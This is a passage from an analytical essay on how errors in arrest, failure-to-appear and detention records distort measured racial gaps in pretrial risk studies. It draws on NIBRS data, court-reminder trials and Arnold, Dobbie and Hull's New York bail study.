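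The middle column helps show where this difference arises. Dividing each group's share of arrests by its share of offenders suggests that, for all nonfatal violent crime, there were about 30% more arrests per Black offender than per white offender. There was no difference among incidents that police heard about, so the gap arose because incidents with Black offenders were more likely to reach the police. For nonfatal violent crime excluding simple assault, reporting was about 28% more common per Black offender. This was partly offset by about 11% fewer arrests per Black offender in reported incidents, which left about 14% more arrests per Black offender overall. These ratios rest on survey shares with wide margins of error, so only their direction deserves much weight.

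Victims may also misjudge an offender's race, but two thirds of them knew at least one of the offenders or had seen them before. Missing answers are a bigger concern, because victims gave no race or ethnicity in 14% of incidents in 2018, including 18% for Black victims and 12% for white victims. Hispanic people made up 18% of those arrested and 14% of offenders, but some victims could not tell whether an offender was Hispanic, so it is unclear how much of that difference is real.

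Newer figures cannot yet replace this comparison. Tapp and Coen found that 28% of violent incidents in 2024 had Black offenders and 47% had white offenders, but they counted incidents, while Beck counted offenders. The share of incidents with no description of race had also risen to 19%. The federal government stopped publishing arrest rates by demographic group after 2020, according to the Council on Criminal Justice's *Who Gets Arrested in America*, which reconstructs them up to 2024.

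The survey's questionnaire is also changing. In 2024 the Bureau of Justice Statistics ran the old and new versions side by side, and the estimated rate of violent crime was 23.3 per 1,000 people with the old one and 28.7 with the new one. Truman and Tapp (2026), in *Preliminary Victimization Estimates from the NCVS, 2025*, warn that results from the two are not comparable. Their 2025 figures do not cover offenders' race, and only 53% of eligible households took part.

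Victims of property crime seldom see the offender, so this kind of check is mostly unavailable. The Sentencing Project's *One in Five* concludes from victim surveys and self-reports that higher arrest rates among people of colour correspond to higher offending for certain violent crimes and, to a lesser extent, for property crimes. This suggests that property arrests overstate the racial gap in offending more than violent arrests do, but the evidence is thin.

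### Violent incidents in 16 states

Fogliato and colleagues examined the step between a police report and an arrest in much more detail. They used the National Incident-Based Reporting System (NIBRS), through which police agencies send the FBI details of each incident they know about, including the race of victims and offenders. The data cover 2007 to 2016 in the 16 states, including Virginia, that sent all their crime data through NIBRS in 2014.

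The researchers kept incidents with one victim and one offender, each recorded as Black or white. They dropped cases that police had closed without an arrest for exceptional reasons, such as a victim's refusal to cooperate. This left about 3.5 million incidents, including 2.7 million simple assaults. Police had arrested 56% of the white offenders and 42% of the Black offenders.

| Offence | Incidents | White offenders arrested | Black offenders arrested |
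|---|---|---|---|
| Murder | 9,181 | 73% | 67% |
| Rape | 103,309 | 27% | 25% |
| Robbery | 101,133 | 36% | 19% |
| Aggravated assault | 596,324 | 62% | 44% |
| Simple assault | 2,669,399 | 57% | 43% |

Much of the racial gap in arrest rates for assault comes from where the assaults happened. In Memphis, police made an arrest in 26% of simple assaults, and 89% of the offenders were Black. In the Nashville area, police made an arrest in 54%, and 57% of the offenders were Black. Within each area, police arrested Black and white offenders at similar rates. But Memphis accounted for 51% of Tennessee's incidents with Black offenders and only 5% of those with white offenders, so its low arrest rate pulled down the statewide rate for Black offenders. Detroit had the same effect in Michigan. Across the 16 states, the average within-state gap for simple assault was six percentage points, compared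 with 13 points when the researchers pooled all the states. The average within-state gap for murder and rape was about two points.

Some of the gap remained within individual police agencies, where arrest rates were usually higher for white offenders. Police may put less effort into cases with Black victims, or residents who distrust the police may be less willing to help them. Fogliato and colleagues discuss both explanations but could not test them, because NIBRS has little information on cooperation. Differences in paperwork may also contribute, because an agency's arrest rate will look too high if it fails to submit incidents that did not lead to an arrest.

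The researchers then used logistic regression to adjust for the victim's and offender's age and sex, weapons, injuries, the location and other details. The coefficient for a white offender was 0.24 for robbery, which would raise a 19% chance of arrest to about 23%. It was only 0.03 for aggravated assault and 0.04 for simple assault, and it was not statistically significant for rape or murder.

These coefficients would be useful for correcting arrest records if they were stable. To test their stability, Fogliato and colleagues repeatedly resampled the incidents so that different kinds of cases dominated, and re-estimated the model each time. A correctly specified model should give about the same race coefficient every time, but theirs changed in size and sometimes in sign. Being white was typically associated with a higher chance of arrest when the victim was white, but this association was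 weaker or reversed when the victim was Black. It was strong only for middle-aged offenders, and weak or negative for assaults in places where nearly all offenders were of one race.

An earlier study by Lantz and Wenger, which Fogliato and colleagues describe, points to the same problem. Black offenders were less likely to be arrested overall, but slightly more likely to be arrested than white people they offended with. People who commit a crime together share the victim, the place and the police response, so comparing them removes many differences that a regression can miss. However, this comparison covers only an unusual kind of crime.

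### How good is violent rearrest as a measure?

Many researchers test risk tools against arrests for violent offences because they consider these the least biased records available. The racial mix of people arrested for violence roughly matches the mix that victims describe. Once police know of a violent incident, they do not seem to arrest Black offenders more often than other offenders, and in assaults and robberies they arrest them less often. Officers also have less discretion over arrests for serious assaults than for minor offences. Beck and Blumstein, whom Fogliato and colleagues cite, concluded that violent arrests could be an almost racially unbiased measure of involvement in crime.

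Cofone and Khern-am-nuai take nearly the opposite view, arguing that nobody has trustworthy numbers on who offends and that the available data only describe arrests. This goes too far for violence, because victims' descriptions of offenders, which do not depend on police decisions, show a substantial racial difference in violent offending. The National Academies' *Reducing Racial Inequality in Crime and Justice* (2023) also lists serious offending, along with arrests and police stops, as differing greatly by race. Their argument is stronger for drug offences, where there is usually no victim to ask.

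A better objection is that arrest records can be right on average but wrong in the place a researcher is studying. National arrest shares match victims' descriptions partly because crimes by Black offenders are reported more often but lead to arrest less often, and these differences offset each other. They may not do so in a particular county. A statewide study may also combine a city like Memphis with places where police make arrests twice as often. If most of the Black defendants live in the city, the records will miss a larger share of their violent offences than of other defendants'. Comparing defendants within one police agency's area would remove much of this error, but not the differences in reporting.

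Zilka, Fogliato and colleagues (2023) tried to estimate how many offences are missing from arrest records for particular demographic groups. Such estimates depend on reporting and arrest rates from elsewhere, which are hard to transfer because they differ so much between cities. NIBRS also has no offender identifiers, so researchers cannot use it to count each person's offences, which they would need to do to convert a chance per offence into a chance per defendant.

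The evidence supports different directions of error for different offences.

| Offence | Likely error in the recorded Black–white gap | Strength of the evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Drugs and traffic | Too large | Fairly strong, but weaker for selling |
| Property | Perhaps somewhat too large | Thin |
| Robbery and assault | Too small after a police report, but reporting can offset this | Good for the average, poor for any one place |
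| Rape | Little racial difference after a police report, but most offences are missing | Moderate |
| Murder | Little racial difference | Moderate, with few cases |

### Any rearrest or violent rearrest

A study that counts any rearrest mixes these errors. The recorded gap is probably too large if most of the arrests are for drug and traffic offences, but it could be too large or too small if most are for assault. Counting only violent arrests removes the offences with the clearest racial bias, but it leaves few rearrests to study. In a national study by Baradaran and McIntyre, police rearrested 16% of released defendants, but only 1.9% for a violent felony.

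Suppose the rearrest rate is a quarter higher for Black defendants than for white defendants. If the outcome is any rearrest, the rates might be 20% and 16%, and a study would need roughly 1,450 defendants in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting the gap. If the outcome is violent felony rearrest, the rates might be 2.4% and 1.9%, and the study would need roughly 14,500 in each group. Many counties do not have that many released defendants in several years of data, so a researcher may find no significant gap in violent rearrest only because the sample is too small.

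False records also distort the measured rates of rare outcomes more than those of common ones. Suppose that 4% of released defendants commit a violent felony, and that police arrest 40% of them for it and wrongly arrest 0.3% of the other defendants for one. The recorded rate is then 1.9%, and about 15% of those records are false. If the wrongful arrest rate were 0.6% for Black defendants and 0.3% for white defendants, with everything else equal, the recorded rate would be about 15% higher for Black defendants. The same difference in wrongful arrests would hardly change a 16% rearrest rate.

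Including simple assaults would make violent rearrest more common and reduce both problems. But police learn of only 40% of simple assaults, and including them makes the racial mix of arrests match victims' descriptions less well. Violent rearrest also leaves out burglaries and thefts that a judge may reasonably want to prevent, so a defendant who breaks into houses while awaiting trial would count as a success.

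## Missed court dates as a record of flight

Some researchers avoid arrest data and measure pretrial failure by missed court dates instead. Dyevre and Shahvaroughi favour this choice, arguing that studies deserve more trust if their outcomes are likely to be accurate and do not depend on police resources or geography. They are right about detection, because police have to find a burglar, but everyone in the courtroom can see when a defendant is absent. The court must still decide whether and how to record the absence, though, and the record rarely shows the reason for it.

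### How an absence gets into the files

If the Norfolk man is not in court when the clerk calls his case, he may have left the state to avoid prosecution. He may also be late, ill or in jail in another county, or the court may have moved the hearing and sent the notice to an old address. Even a defendant in the local jail can miss a hearing because nobody brought him to court, as Gur points out in *Shifting the Narrative*, drawing on experience at the Philadelphia District Attorney's Office.

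Most justice systems define a failure to appear (FTA) by a bench warrant, a judge's order to arrest someone who missed court. *Court Nonappearance and New Case Filings* (Kennedy, Blair and Wosje, 2022), a report for the US National Institute of Corrections, describes how some judges issue the warrant at once, some wait until the end of the day, and some give the defendant time to come in. In some states judges can decline to issue one if the defendant had a good reason, such as sickness. Some courts count a late arrival as an FTA, according to *Failures to Appear*, a page on the campaign site Mapping Pretrial Injustice. Prison Policy Initiative's *High stakes mistakes* identifies four states that treat a missed date as an offence without proof of intent, while other states weigh the circumstances or allow a grace period.

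Researchers then add their own definitions.

| Records | What counts as an FTA |
|---|---|
| Virginia's statewide pretrial data | A charge for failing to appear |
| Utah trial of the PSA | A bench warrant for missing a required date |
| Philadelphia court dockets | A note that the defendant missed at least one date |
| Texas driving licence holds | A hold for failing to appear or failing to pay |

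The Utah definition comes from *Triage Score* (2026), which uses a randomised trial of giving judges the PSA score. If the Norfolk man arrived two hours late and the judge took no action, a clerk's note might still put him in data like Philadelphia's, but he would not appear in data like Utah's or Virginia's.

The Texas records are the least suitable for measuring missed court dates. They mix people who missed court with people who owe money, and a court can place several holds on one licence. Texas Appleseed's *Measuring Failure to Appear in TX Courts* (2026) reports an average of five to eight holds per person, so a count of holds greatly overstates the number of people.

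Under a definition based on charges, measured flight can also change when the rate of missed court dates does not. Kennedy and colleagues cite data from large urban courts in which the failure-to-appear rate for felony defendants stayed steady while convictions for failing to appear rose. They add that courts often record warrants late or inconsistently, and that many data systems have no specific entry for a missed date, which makes it hard to tell warrants for missed dates from other warrants.

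Judges' discretion to excuse absences can create a racial gap in warrants. Suppose 20% of Black defendants and 20% of white defendants miss a hearing, and judges excuse 10% of the Black defendants' absences and 30% of the white defendants'. If they issue warrants for the rest, the warrant rates are 18% and 14%. A researcher who treats warrants as the true outcome would wrongly conclude that Black defendants were more likely to miss court, and would use a gap created by judges' leniency towards white defendants to justify detaining more Black defendants.

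### Hearings, cases and people

Failure-to-appear (FTA) rates also depend on whether they count court dates or people. In 2022, about 10% to 15% of scheduled court dates for clients of the Santa Clara County Public Defender Office in California ended in a bench warrant, but nearly a third of clients received at least one warrant that year (Chohlas-Wood, Coots and colleagues, 2025, *Automated reminders reduce incarceration for missed court dates*).

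The longer a case lasts, the more chances a defendant has to miss a date. If the chance of missing any one hearing is 10%, and each hearing is independent of the others, the chance of missing at least one of *n* hearings is

1 − 0.9ⁿ.

If a defendant has an independent 10% chance of missing each hearing, the chance of missing at least one is 10% with one hearing, 27% with three, 47% with six and 65% with ten. Real absences cluster in the same people, so the rate rises more slowly than this, but it still rises.

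Suppose that Black defendants' cases take six hearings on average and white defendants' cases take four, perhaps because of different charges or slower lawyers. If everyone had a 10% chance of missing each hearing, about 47% of Black defendants and 34% of white defendants would have a failure to appear (FTA) on record. The gap would come entirely from the number of hearings. In *Does Cash Bail Deter Misconduct?*, Ouss and Stevenson (2022) report that 61% of cases in Philadelphia ended within six months and 80% within ten. They count a case as an FTA if the defendant missed at least one date, so defendants in the slowest fifth of cases had much more time in which to miss one. They reran their analysis with different time windows to check that this did not drive their results.

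Counting hearings removes this problem, but a pooled rate of missed hearings gives forgetful people more weight than fugitives. Once a defendant disappears, a court usually has no reason to schedule more hearings until police find him. Someone who flees after the first hearing therefore adds one missed hearing to the total, while someone who forgets two hearings out of ten adds two.

Counting cases can also inflate the rate. In the Philadelphia data, 8.5% of cases involved a defendant with several cases brought on the same day, so one missed court date could be recorded as an FTA in each. Ouss and Stevenson dropped these duplicates. Headline figures often don't explain how cases were counted. The Appeal's *The 'Failure to Appear' Fallacy* reports that the district clerk in Harris County, Texas, announced that 43% of people released without cash bail in the second half of 2017 had failed to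 appear. Comparing that figure with another county's rate requires knowing what the clerk counted and for how long.

The simplest remedy is to compare defendants at their first scheduled hearing, as Chohlas-Wood and colleagues do for their main result. This gives each defendant one chance to miss court, but it ignores later absences.

### Other people miss court too

*Systemic Failure to Appear in Court* (Graef, Mayson and colleagues, 2024), the largest study of court absences in one city, covers Philadelphia from 2010 to 2020. It found that defendants failed to appear in 19% of cases, and that an essential witness or a private attorney missed at least one hearing in 53% of cases.

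The study began when Megan Stevenson and Aurélie Ouss noticed how often court clerks' notes mentioned absent police officers and victims. Stevenson told the interviewer for APPR's *Showing Up for Court* that they were using the notes to build an FTA measure for their cash bail study. Philadelphia had no system for tracking these absences, so the researchers wrote code to extract them from the docket notes, which clerks had written for other purposes. Gur explains that clerks did not enter the information in a standard way and sometimes left out details such as which witness was missing. The code could not detect absences that clerks didn't record, so the measure probably misses some absences of every kind.

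Comparing 53% with 19% overstates the difference between witnesses and defendants, because the first figure covers several people per case. If a case needed four witnesses and each independently had a 17% chance of missing a hearing, at least one would be missing in 53% of cases, even though each witness would be slightly more reliable than the average defendant. Separate figures for police officers and victims reduce this problem a little. Officers failed to appear in 31% of the cases where they had a subpoena, and victims in 47%, but a case can involve several officers, and prosecutors sometimes summon extra ones in the hope that one will come.

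Private attorneys make a fairer comparison, since a defendant usually has only one. The ABA Journal reports that they missed a hearing in 36% of their cases. A lawyer who misses a hearing is probably double-booked, not fleeing. In a 2024 article on officers' absences, Graef and colleagues also point to scheduling conflicts and poor notice as causes that officers, witnesses and defendants share. So absence rates can be high without anyone trying to flee, at least in Philadelphia. Mayson told the ABA Journal that the researchers could not say definitively how other cities compare.

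Police officers' absences also affect how often defendants miss court. When an officer doesn't come, the prosecutor can ask for a postponement, which gives the defendant another date to remember.

### What happens when courts send reminders

Randomised trials of reminders offer some evidence on why defendants miss court. A text message can help someone who forgot or misunderstood the date, but it should do little for someone determined to stay away.

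In the most recent large trial, Chohlas-Wood and colleagues randomly assigned 5,709 Santa Clara public defender clients to receive either no reminders or text messages seven days, three days and one day before each court date. The trial ran from May 2022 to August 2023. At the first court date, judges issued a warrant for 12.1% of clients without reminders and 9.7% of clients with them, a reduction of about a fifth. Judges sent 6.6% of clients without reminders to jail on a bench warrant, compared with 5.2% of clients with them.

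Their review lists five earlier trials of text messages, by Emanuel and Ho; Fishbane, Ouss and Shah (2020), in *Behavioral nudges reduce failure to appear for court*; Chivers and Barnes; Lowenkamp and colleagues; and Owens and Sloan.

| Trial | Defendants | Outcome | Rate without reminders | Change (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chivers and Barnes | 946 | Warrant at court date | 22.5% | +1.8, not significant |
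| Lowenkamp and colleagues | 10,228 | FTA at court date | 13% | −2, not significant |
| Fishbane and colleagues | 20,234 | FTA or warrant at summons hearing | 37.9% | −9.9 |
| Emanuel and Ho | 30,870 | FTA at first formal hearing | 21% | −8.2 |
| Owens and Sloan | 1,096 | FTA at court date | 50% | −6, not significant |
| Chohlas-Wood and colleagues | 5,709 | Warrant at first court date | 12.1% | −2.5 |

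The 9.9-point drop in New York City is a 26% reduction, more than the 13% to 21% that Fishbane and colleagues give for their whole project. The 26% appears to be for the most effective messages. The project also included a redesigned summons form, which made the date, place and consequences easier to see and cut failures to appear by 13%. The two earlier trials with clear effects covered only minor offences, while 36% of the Santa Clara clients faced felony charges.

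### How many absences are flight?

The Santa Clara result means that at least a fifth of the absences that led to warrants at the first court date came from people who would have attended with a reminder. The other absences were not necessarily flight, because reminders can't provide childcare or a day off work, and some never arrive. Of the 2,898 clients in the reminder group, 57 replied that the sender had the wrong number. The trial also left out clients with no mobile number on file, who were about a third of the office's clients with court dates in that period and may be the hardest to notify.

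The reminders briefly mentioned the consequences of missing court, so they may have persuaded a few people who were reluctant to go. But people who changed their plans because of a text message were hardly trying to flee.

Kennedy and colleagues cite data on felony defendants in large urban counties showing that only 3% of those who missed a court date were still fugitives a year after the warrant. This figure underestimates flight because it leaves out defendants who ran but were back in custody within the year. The true share of FTAs that are flight probably lies between 3% and 80%, but this range is only a rough guide because the two figures come from different kinds of defendants.

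Other evidence suggests that the share is towards the lower end. People facing long sentences have the most reason to run, yet in North Carolina about one in 20 people with felony cases missed a court date, compared with one in five people charged with traffic misdemeanours. Traffic misdemeanours accounted for 82% of the state's missed appearances. This gap may exist partly because judges detain the felony defendants they consider most likely to flee, but detention can hardly explain why so many people miss traffic hearings.

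Ouss and Stevenson tested whether having money at stake makes defendants return to court. In February 2018, Philadelphia's new district attorney stopped asking for cash bail for 25 kinds of offence. The share of eligible defendants released on a simple promise to return rose by 11 percentage points, and failures to appear did not detectably increase. If many absences were calculated decisions, removing a financial penalty should have produced more of them. However, most of the affected defendants would otherwise have paid a deposit of $500 or less, or nothing upfront, and a missed date still led to a warrant. The result is weak evidence about people who face years in prison.

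Defendants who missed court give similar reasons in surveys. The National Center for State Courts' *Missing In Actions* cites a 2025 survey by the Crime and Justice Institute in which not knowing about the court date was one of the top reasons. People arrested for missing court have a motive to give an innocent explanation, so the trials are better evidence than the surveys. In lab experiments, Fishbane and colleagues found that laypeople saw missed court dates as more intentional than criminal justice professionals did.

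### Race and the reasons for absence

*End-to-End Optimization and Learning of Fair Court Schedules* (2024) describes earlier findings on whether race, gender and age predict missed court dates as inconsistent, and identifies poverty as the factor most consistently associated with absence. Since Black defendants are poorer on average, problems that come with poverty (unstable addresses, rigid working hours, no car) could lead them to miss court more often even if they are equally willing to face the charges.

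In an appendix to the 2023 preprint of the Santa Clara trial, Black clients had about 30% lower odds than white clients of receiving a warrant at the first court date, after adjustment for age, charges, past warrants and many other factors. Over the whole trial period there was no clear difference. Only about 11% of the clients were Black, so these estimates are imprecise. If Black clients had received more warrants in the past because of judges' decisions or their circumstances, controlling for past warrants would also hide part of that difference.

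In the same appendix, clients with a home address on file had a little over half the odds of a warrant at the first date, and the odds rose by about 70% for each year since the office had last updated the client's phone record. Both patterns are consistent with clients missing court because they weren't notified, although unstable lives could also produce them. Black clients made up 11% of the office's clients and 12% of those with a mobile number on file, so missing numbers would not explain a racial gap there. Distance from home to court made no visible difference. J-PAL's *Can Transportation Subsidies Reduce Failures to Appear in Criminal Court?* reports that a pilot of transit subsidies in King County, Washington, had little effect on failures to appear, though Covid-19 disrupted the pilot.

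Racial disparities look larger in warrant arrests. In Pima County, Arizona, Black people accounted for 9% of arrests on failure-to-appear warrants in 2014 but 4% of the county's population. This comparison doesn't show whether Black people missed court dates at a higher rate, made up a larger share of criminal cases, or had more frequent contact with police.

Nobody seems to have measured separately for Black and white defendants what share of recorded failures to appear are flight.

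| Per 1,000 released defendants | Black | White |
|---|---|---|
| Fled | 20 | 20 |
| Missed court for another reason | 180 | 100 |
| Recorded FTA | 200 | 120 |
| Share of FTAs that were flight | 10% | 17% |
| Specificity of FTA as a record of absence | 100% | 100% |
| Specificity of FTA as a record of flight | 82% | 90% |

The court recorded every absence correctly, and there is no racial gap in flight. The recorded gap in failures to appear (FTAs) is still eight points, because many of the absences were not flight, and more of those belong to Black defendants. A judge who detained more Black defendants to prevent flight could cite these records as justification. The records would also raise later risk scores, which often count past FTAs.

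### Is FTA a better outcome than rearrest?

Whether failure to appear (FTA) is a good outcome measure depends on what the law allows judges to consider. Virginia's pretrial law refers to assuring appearance, and on that reading an absence is a failure whatever its cause. FTA is then a good measure, and better than drug arrests, because courts notice nearly every absence. But if the aim is to predict who will flee, FTA is a poor measure. Gouldin argues in *Defining Flight Risk* that flight and nonappearance are different risks that call for different responses, and that the law requires courts to distinguish them but risk tools do not. A text message that costs a few cents can prevent some absences, so the same FTA rate is a weaker reason for detention if most of the absences are due to forgetfulness.

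Dyevre and Shahvaroughi's claim about geography is the weakest part of their argument. Failure-to-appear (FTA) rates typically run from 10% to 20% per court date, and reach 50% in some places. Spohn (2023), in *What Predicts Failure to Appear for Court Hearings?*, studied four Arizona counties and found that the chance of an FTA depended on the county as well as the defendant and the case. Comparing defendants within one court, preferably before the same judge, removes much of this variation.

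FTA also depends partly on policing. A defendant may miss a hearing because he is in jail in another county, so heavier policing can raise a group's FTA rate. Policing matters even more if a study counts arrests on FTA warrants, because officers rarely look for people with bench warrants and usually find them by chance, for example during a traffic stop. Only half of the Santa Clara clients who received warrants between 2019 and 2021 went to jail on them within two years. Missed hearings can also distort rearrest data, because a file that includes warrant arrests would count a man who forgot a hearing as a reoffender.

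Researchers could measure flight more accurately by counting only long absences. Mapping Pretrial Injustice suggests that risk scores would look very different if courts recorded an FTA only after someone had been missing for six months or a year. That would exclude most of the people who were late, ill or confused. However, it would also exclude a fugitive whom police caught after a month, and how soon police catch someone depends on where they patrol and whom they stop. A stricter definition of flight would therefore bring back some of the dependence on policing that FTA seemed to avoid.

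## Missing outcomes for people who are detained

Even if a court recorded every missed hearing and new offence correctly, it would not know how the people it detained would have behaved if released. Their files show no failures because they were in jail. Researchers call this the selective labels problem, because judges' own decisions determine whose outcomes are observed. It affects the two groups unequally, since judges detained about 23% of white defendants and 30% of Black defendants in the New York City cases described below.

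### Why released defendants are a poor guide

The failure rate of released defendants can be a misleading measure of a group's risk because it depends on whom the judge releases. Suppose a court has 1,000 Black and 1,000 white defendants. In each group, 600 people have a 20% chance of failing and 400 have a 50% chance. The judge releases all the lower-risk people, plus 300 of the higher-risk white defendants and 100 of the higher-risk Black defendants.

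| | Black | White |
|---|---|---|
| Released | 700 | 900 |
| Released and failed | 170 | 270 |
| Failure rate among released defendants | 24% | 30% |
| Failure rate if the judge released everyone | 32% | 32% |

The two groups are equally risky, but the released Black defendants fail less often because the judge held them to a stricter standard. Counting detained people as successes makes the comparison worse, with failure rates of 17% for Black defendants and 27% for white defendants. A judge who was stricter with white defendants would produce the opposite error. Failure rates among released defendants alone don't show whether a difference comes from the defendants or from the judge.

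### Extending the line to full release

*Measuring Racial Discrimination in Bail Decisions* (Arnold, Dobbie and Hull, 2020) uses the way New York City assigns bail cases to estimate what the failure rates would be if judges released everyone. In each of the city's five county courthouses, a supervising judge schedules day and night shifts, and defendants go before whichever judge is on duty soon after their arrest. Among people arrested at the same time and place, the choice of judge is close to random, so strict and lenient judges see similar defendants.

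If one of these judges released everybody, the failure rate among that judge's defendants would be the average risk of the whole group. No judge does, but we can roughly estimate that rate from how failure rates differ between judges who release more people and judges who release fewer. Suppose two judges each see 1,000 similar defendants.

| | Released | Failed | Failure rate among released defendants |
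|---|---|---|---|
| Stricter judge | 700 | 105 | 15% |
| More lenient judge | 900 | 180 | 20% |
| Line extended to full release | 1,000 | 225 | 22.5% |

The failure rate rises by 5 points as the release rate rises by 20, so extending a straight line over the last 10 points adds 2.5 and gives an estimated failure rate of 22.5% if everyone were released. Releasing 200 more people added 75 failures, a rate of 37.5%. The line implies that releasing the last 100 would add 45 more, a rate of 45%. The rate could plausibly keep rising if judges detain the riskiest people, but nobody observed how those 100 people would behave if released. Without assuming a straight line, we would know only that the average risk is between 18%, if none of them would fail, and 28%, if all of them would.

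Arnold and colleagues did this for 268 judges, with separate fits for Black and white defendants. They tried a straight line, a quadratic curve and a "local linear" fit, which gives the most weight to the judges with the highest release rates.

| Method of extension | Average risk, white | Average risk, Black | Release gap at equal risk (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Straight line | 33.8% | 40.0% | 5.4 |
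| Quadratic curve | 31.9% | 39.4% | 5.4 |
| Local linear | 34.6% | 43.6% | 4.2 |

These averages are well above the failure rates of released defendants, which were 26.6% for white defendants and 33.2% for Black defendants.

### From average risk to a gap among equals

A group's average risk is enough to calculate how often a judge releases people who would fail and people who would succeed, even though nobody knows which detained people belong to which category. In the example, 72% of the more lenient judge's defendants were released and succeeded, and 18% were released and failed. If everyone were released, 77.5% would succeed and 22.5% would fail. This means the judge released 93% of the people who would succeed (72 divided by 77.5) and 80% of the people who would fail (18 divided by 22.5).

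The same arithmetic for New York City, with the local linear estimates, gives these release rates:

| | White | Black | Gap (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| All defendants | 76.5% | 69.7% | 6.8 |
| People who would not fail | 85.5% | 83.1% | 2.4 |
| People who would fail | 59.4% | 52.4% | 7.0 |
| Average, if 39.2% of each group would fail | 75.3% | 71.0% | 4.2 |

The last row gives both groups the same mix of people, using the average risk of all defendants together, so the remaining gap is an estimate of the equal-risk gap. (The gaps are calculated from unrounded rates.)

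### The New York results

Arnold and colleagues began with 1,458,056 arraignments, or first hearings, between November 2008 and November 2013. They kept 595,186 after dropping some cases, including those that ended at the hearing. They defined failure as a missed court date or a new arrest before the case closed. They counted Hispanic people as Black or white according to their recorded race.

Judges released 76.7% of white defendants and 69.5% of Black defendants, a raw gap of 7.2 points. Comparing cases from the same courtroom, shift, weekday, month and year reduced the gap to 6.8 points. Correcting for risk left 4.2 of those points, or 62%, and the other two ways of extending the line left 79%. The paper's summary figure is about two thirds. By the paper's estimate, judges would have had to release about 2,600 more Black defendants a year to close the gap.

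Arnold and colleagues also estimate that 87% of the judges were more likely to release white defendants than Black defendants with the same recorded outcome. A judge's racial gap in release rates in earlier cases helped predict the gap in later ones, so chance explains only part of the variation between judges. The gap looks larger among people who would fail if released than among people who would not, but neither estimate is precise enough to differ reliably from zero by itself.

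Many studies also adjust for charges and criminal history, which here reduces the 4.2 points to 3.5. Arnold and colleagues prefer the larger figure because unequal treatment can work through those characteristics. If judges give too much weight to a type of charge that is more common among Black defendants but doesn't predict failure, adjusting for the charge hides that unequal treatment.

### How much depends on the line?

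The weakest step is the extension to full release, because it concerns people whom nearly every judge detains. Arnold and colleagues' best defence is a set of estimates that avoids this step. They took judges who release about 90% of defendants and allowed for anywhere from none to all of the remaining 10% failing. This put average risk between 27.7% and 37.7% for white defendants and between 34.9% and 44.9% for Black defendants. For any values in these ranges, the equal-risk gap was between 3.5 and 7.3 points. Starting from judges who release 80%, it was between 2.1 and 9.2 points. If white risk is 34.6%, the gap would vanish only if Black risk were 51.6%. That 17-point difference in risk is almost twice the largest they estimated.

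They also tested the method on a quantity they could check. They used charges, criminal histories and other details to predict the chance of failure for every defendant, detained or released. They then extended the lines using only the predictions for released people and compared the result with the true average prediction for all defendants. The 95% confidence interval of the local linear fit included the true average for Black defendants and narrowly missed the one for white defendants. This is encouraging, but the test covers only differences that appear in the files, and detained people may be riskier in ways that only the judge noticed.

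Some of the other checks are less reassuring than the paper suggests. The checks that let each judge's behaviour drift over time gave estimates from 2.7 to 4.6 points, with standard errors between 2 and 8 points, so none reliably differs from zero. The estimate for people charged with violent offences was 10.7 points, with a standard error of about 40.

The comparison of non-Hispanic white defendants with all Black or Hispanic defendants gives the oddest result. The gap was 8.4 points before the correction for risk and 8.9, 11.2 or 21.3 points after it, depending on the extrapolation method. The minority defendants' estimated risk was much higher on average, so the correction should have reduced the gap. It can increase the gap only if, in at least one group, judges were more likely to release people who would fail than people who would not. Poor extrapolation seems a more likely explanation.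 The main comparison of Black and white defendants doesn't have this problem.

### Random assignment and judges' skill

The method also requires that judges see similar defendants. Arnold and colleagues found that defendants' characteristics were only weakly related to their judge's leniency. They could not reject random assignment, although the test came fairly close to rejecting it for Black defendants (p = 0.10). They excluded the more than 40% of cases that ended or were put on course for dismissal at the first hearing. This could bias the results if lenient judges disposed of more cases at that hearing, but they found no relationship between a judge's leniency and the share of cases disposed of.

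The method also assumes that judges affect failure only by releasing or detaining people. A judge who set higher bail might make released defendants more careful, which would distort the line. The authors admit that they can't test this assumption directly. They argue that bail judges make only one decision in a case, and they cite Ouss and Stevenson's finding that reducing the use of cash bail in Philadelphia did not increase missed court dates.

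Differences in judges' skill are a subtler issue. Studies that use random assignment often assume that a lenient judge would release everyone a stricter judge would, and some others. Arnold and colleagues note in an October 2020 draft that Imbens and Angrist, who proposed the assumption, thought it unlikely to hold when officials weigh several criteria. It clearly does not hold in New York, where judges with similar release rates had quite different failure rates among the people they released.

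Arnold and colleagues don't need that assumption, so judges can rank defendants differently and some can be better than others at spotting likely failures. The accuracy of the extrapolation depends on how skill relates to leniency. A straight line works if the two are unrelated on average, and a quadratic curve works if skill changes steadily with leniency. If the relationship is more complicated, both can be wrong. Suppose the judge who releases 90% in the example is unusually skilled and has a failure rate of 18% instead of 20%. The line then reaches 19.5% at full release, three points too low. An error like this would distort the estimated racial gap less if it were about the same for both groups.

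### Is the remaining gap discrimination?

A judge has to guess how a defendant would behave if released from the charge, the record and a hearing that lasts a few minutes. If one group is riskier on average, a judge who estimates risk accurately and applies the same standard to everyone can still detain a larger share of that group's members who would have behaved well. Economists call this statistical discrimination. Some of them, including Canay, Mogstad and Mountjoy, would test for bias by comparing defendants who look the same to the judge except for race, rather than defendants who would behave the same if released.

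Arnold and colleagues chose their measure to match disparate impact, a legal doctrine under which a practice can be unlawful because of its unequal effects, regardless of intent. They say such a gap would probably be necessary to win a disparate impact case but might not be sufficient. Their 4.2-point gap is not a measure of prejudice.

To look for prejudice, they fitted a model in which each judge receives a noisy signal of a defendant's risk and applies a standard that may differ by race. In this model, 65% of the white defendants whom judges only just decided to release went on to fail, compared with 58% of such Black defendants. That suggests a stricter standard for Black defendants, but the evidence is borderline because the standard error is about half the size of the difference. When they removed the difference in standards by changing Black release rates, the model's 4.7-point gap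 became a 4.2-point gap in favour of Black defendants. Changing white release rates instead left almost no gap. So different standards seem to matter, although this conclusion depends on the model more than the 4.2 points do.

### Errors in the records remain

Extending the line estimates the failures that the files would have shown if judges had released everyone. It does not correct for failures that go unrecorded. If police arrest a larger share of Black reoffenders than of white ones, the estimate of Black risk is too high relative to white risk, and the corrected gap has the same error.

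A hypothetical example shows the effect. A judge releases 90% of people who would not fail and 60% of people who would, regardless of race, so the true equal-risk gap is zero. New York's judges seem to tell the two groups apart roughly this well. The example assumes that the files contain no false records, that the failures missing from them are a random subset, and that the extrapolation works perfectly. A positive estimate means apparent discrimination against Black defendants.

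| True failure rate (Black, white) | Share of failures on record (Black, white) | Estimated gap (points) |
|---|---|---|
| 40%, 30% | 100%, 100% | 0 |
| 30%, 30% | 60%, 45% | −1.1 |
| 40%, 30% | 60%, 60% | 1.5 |
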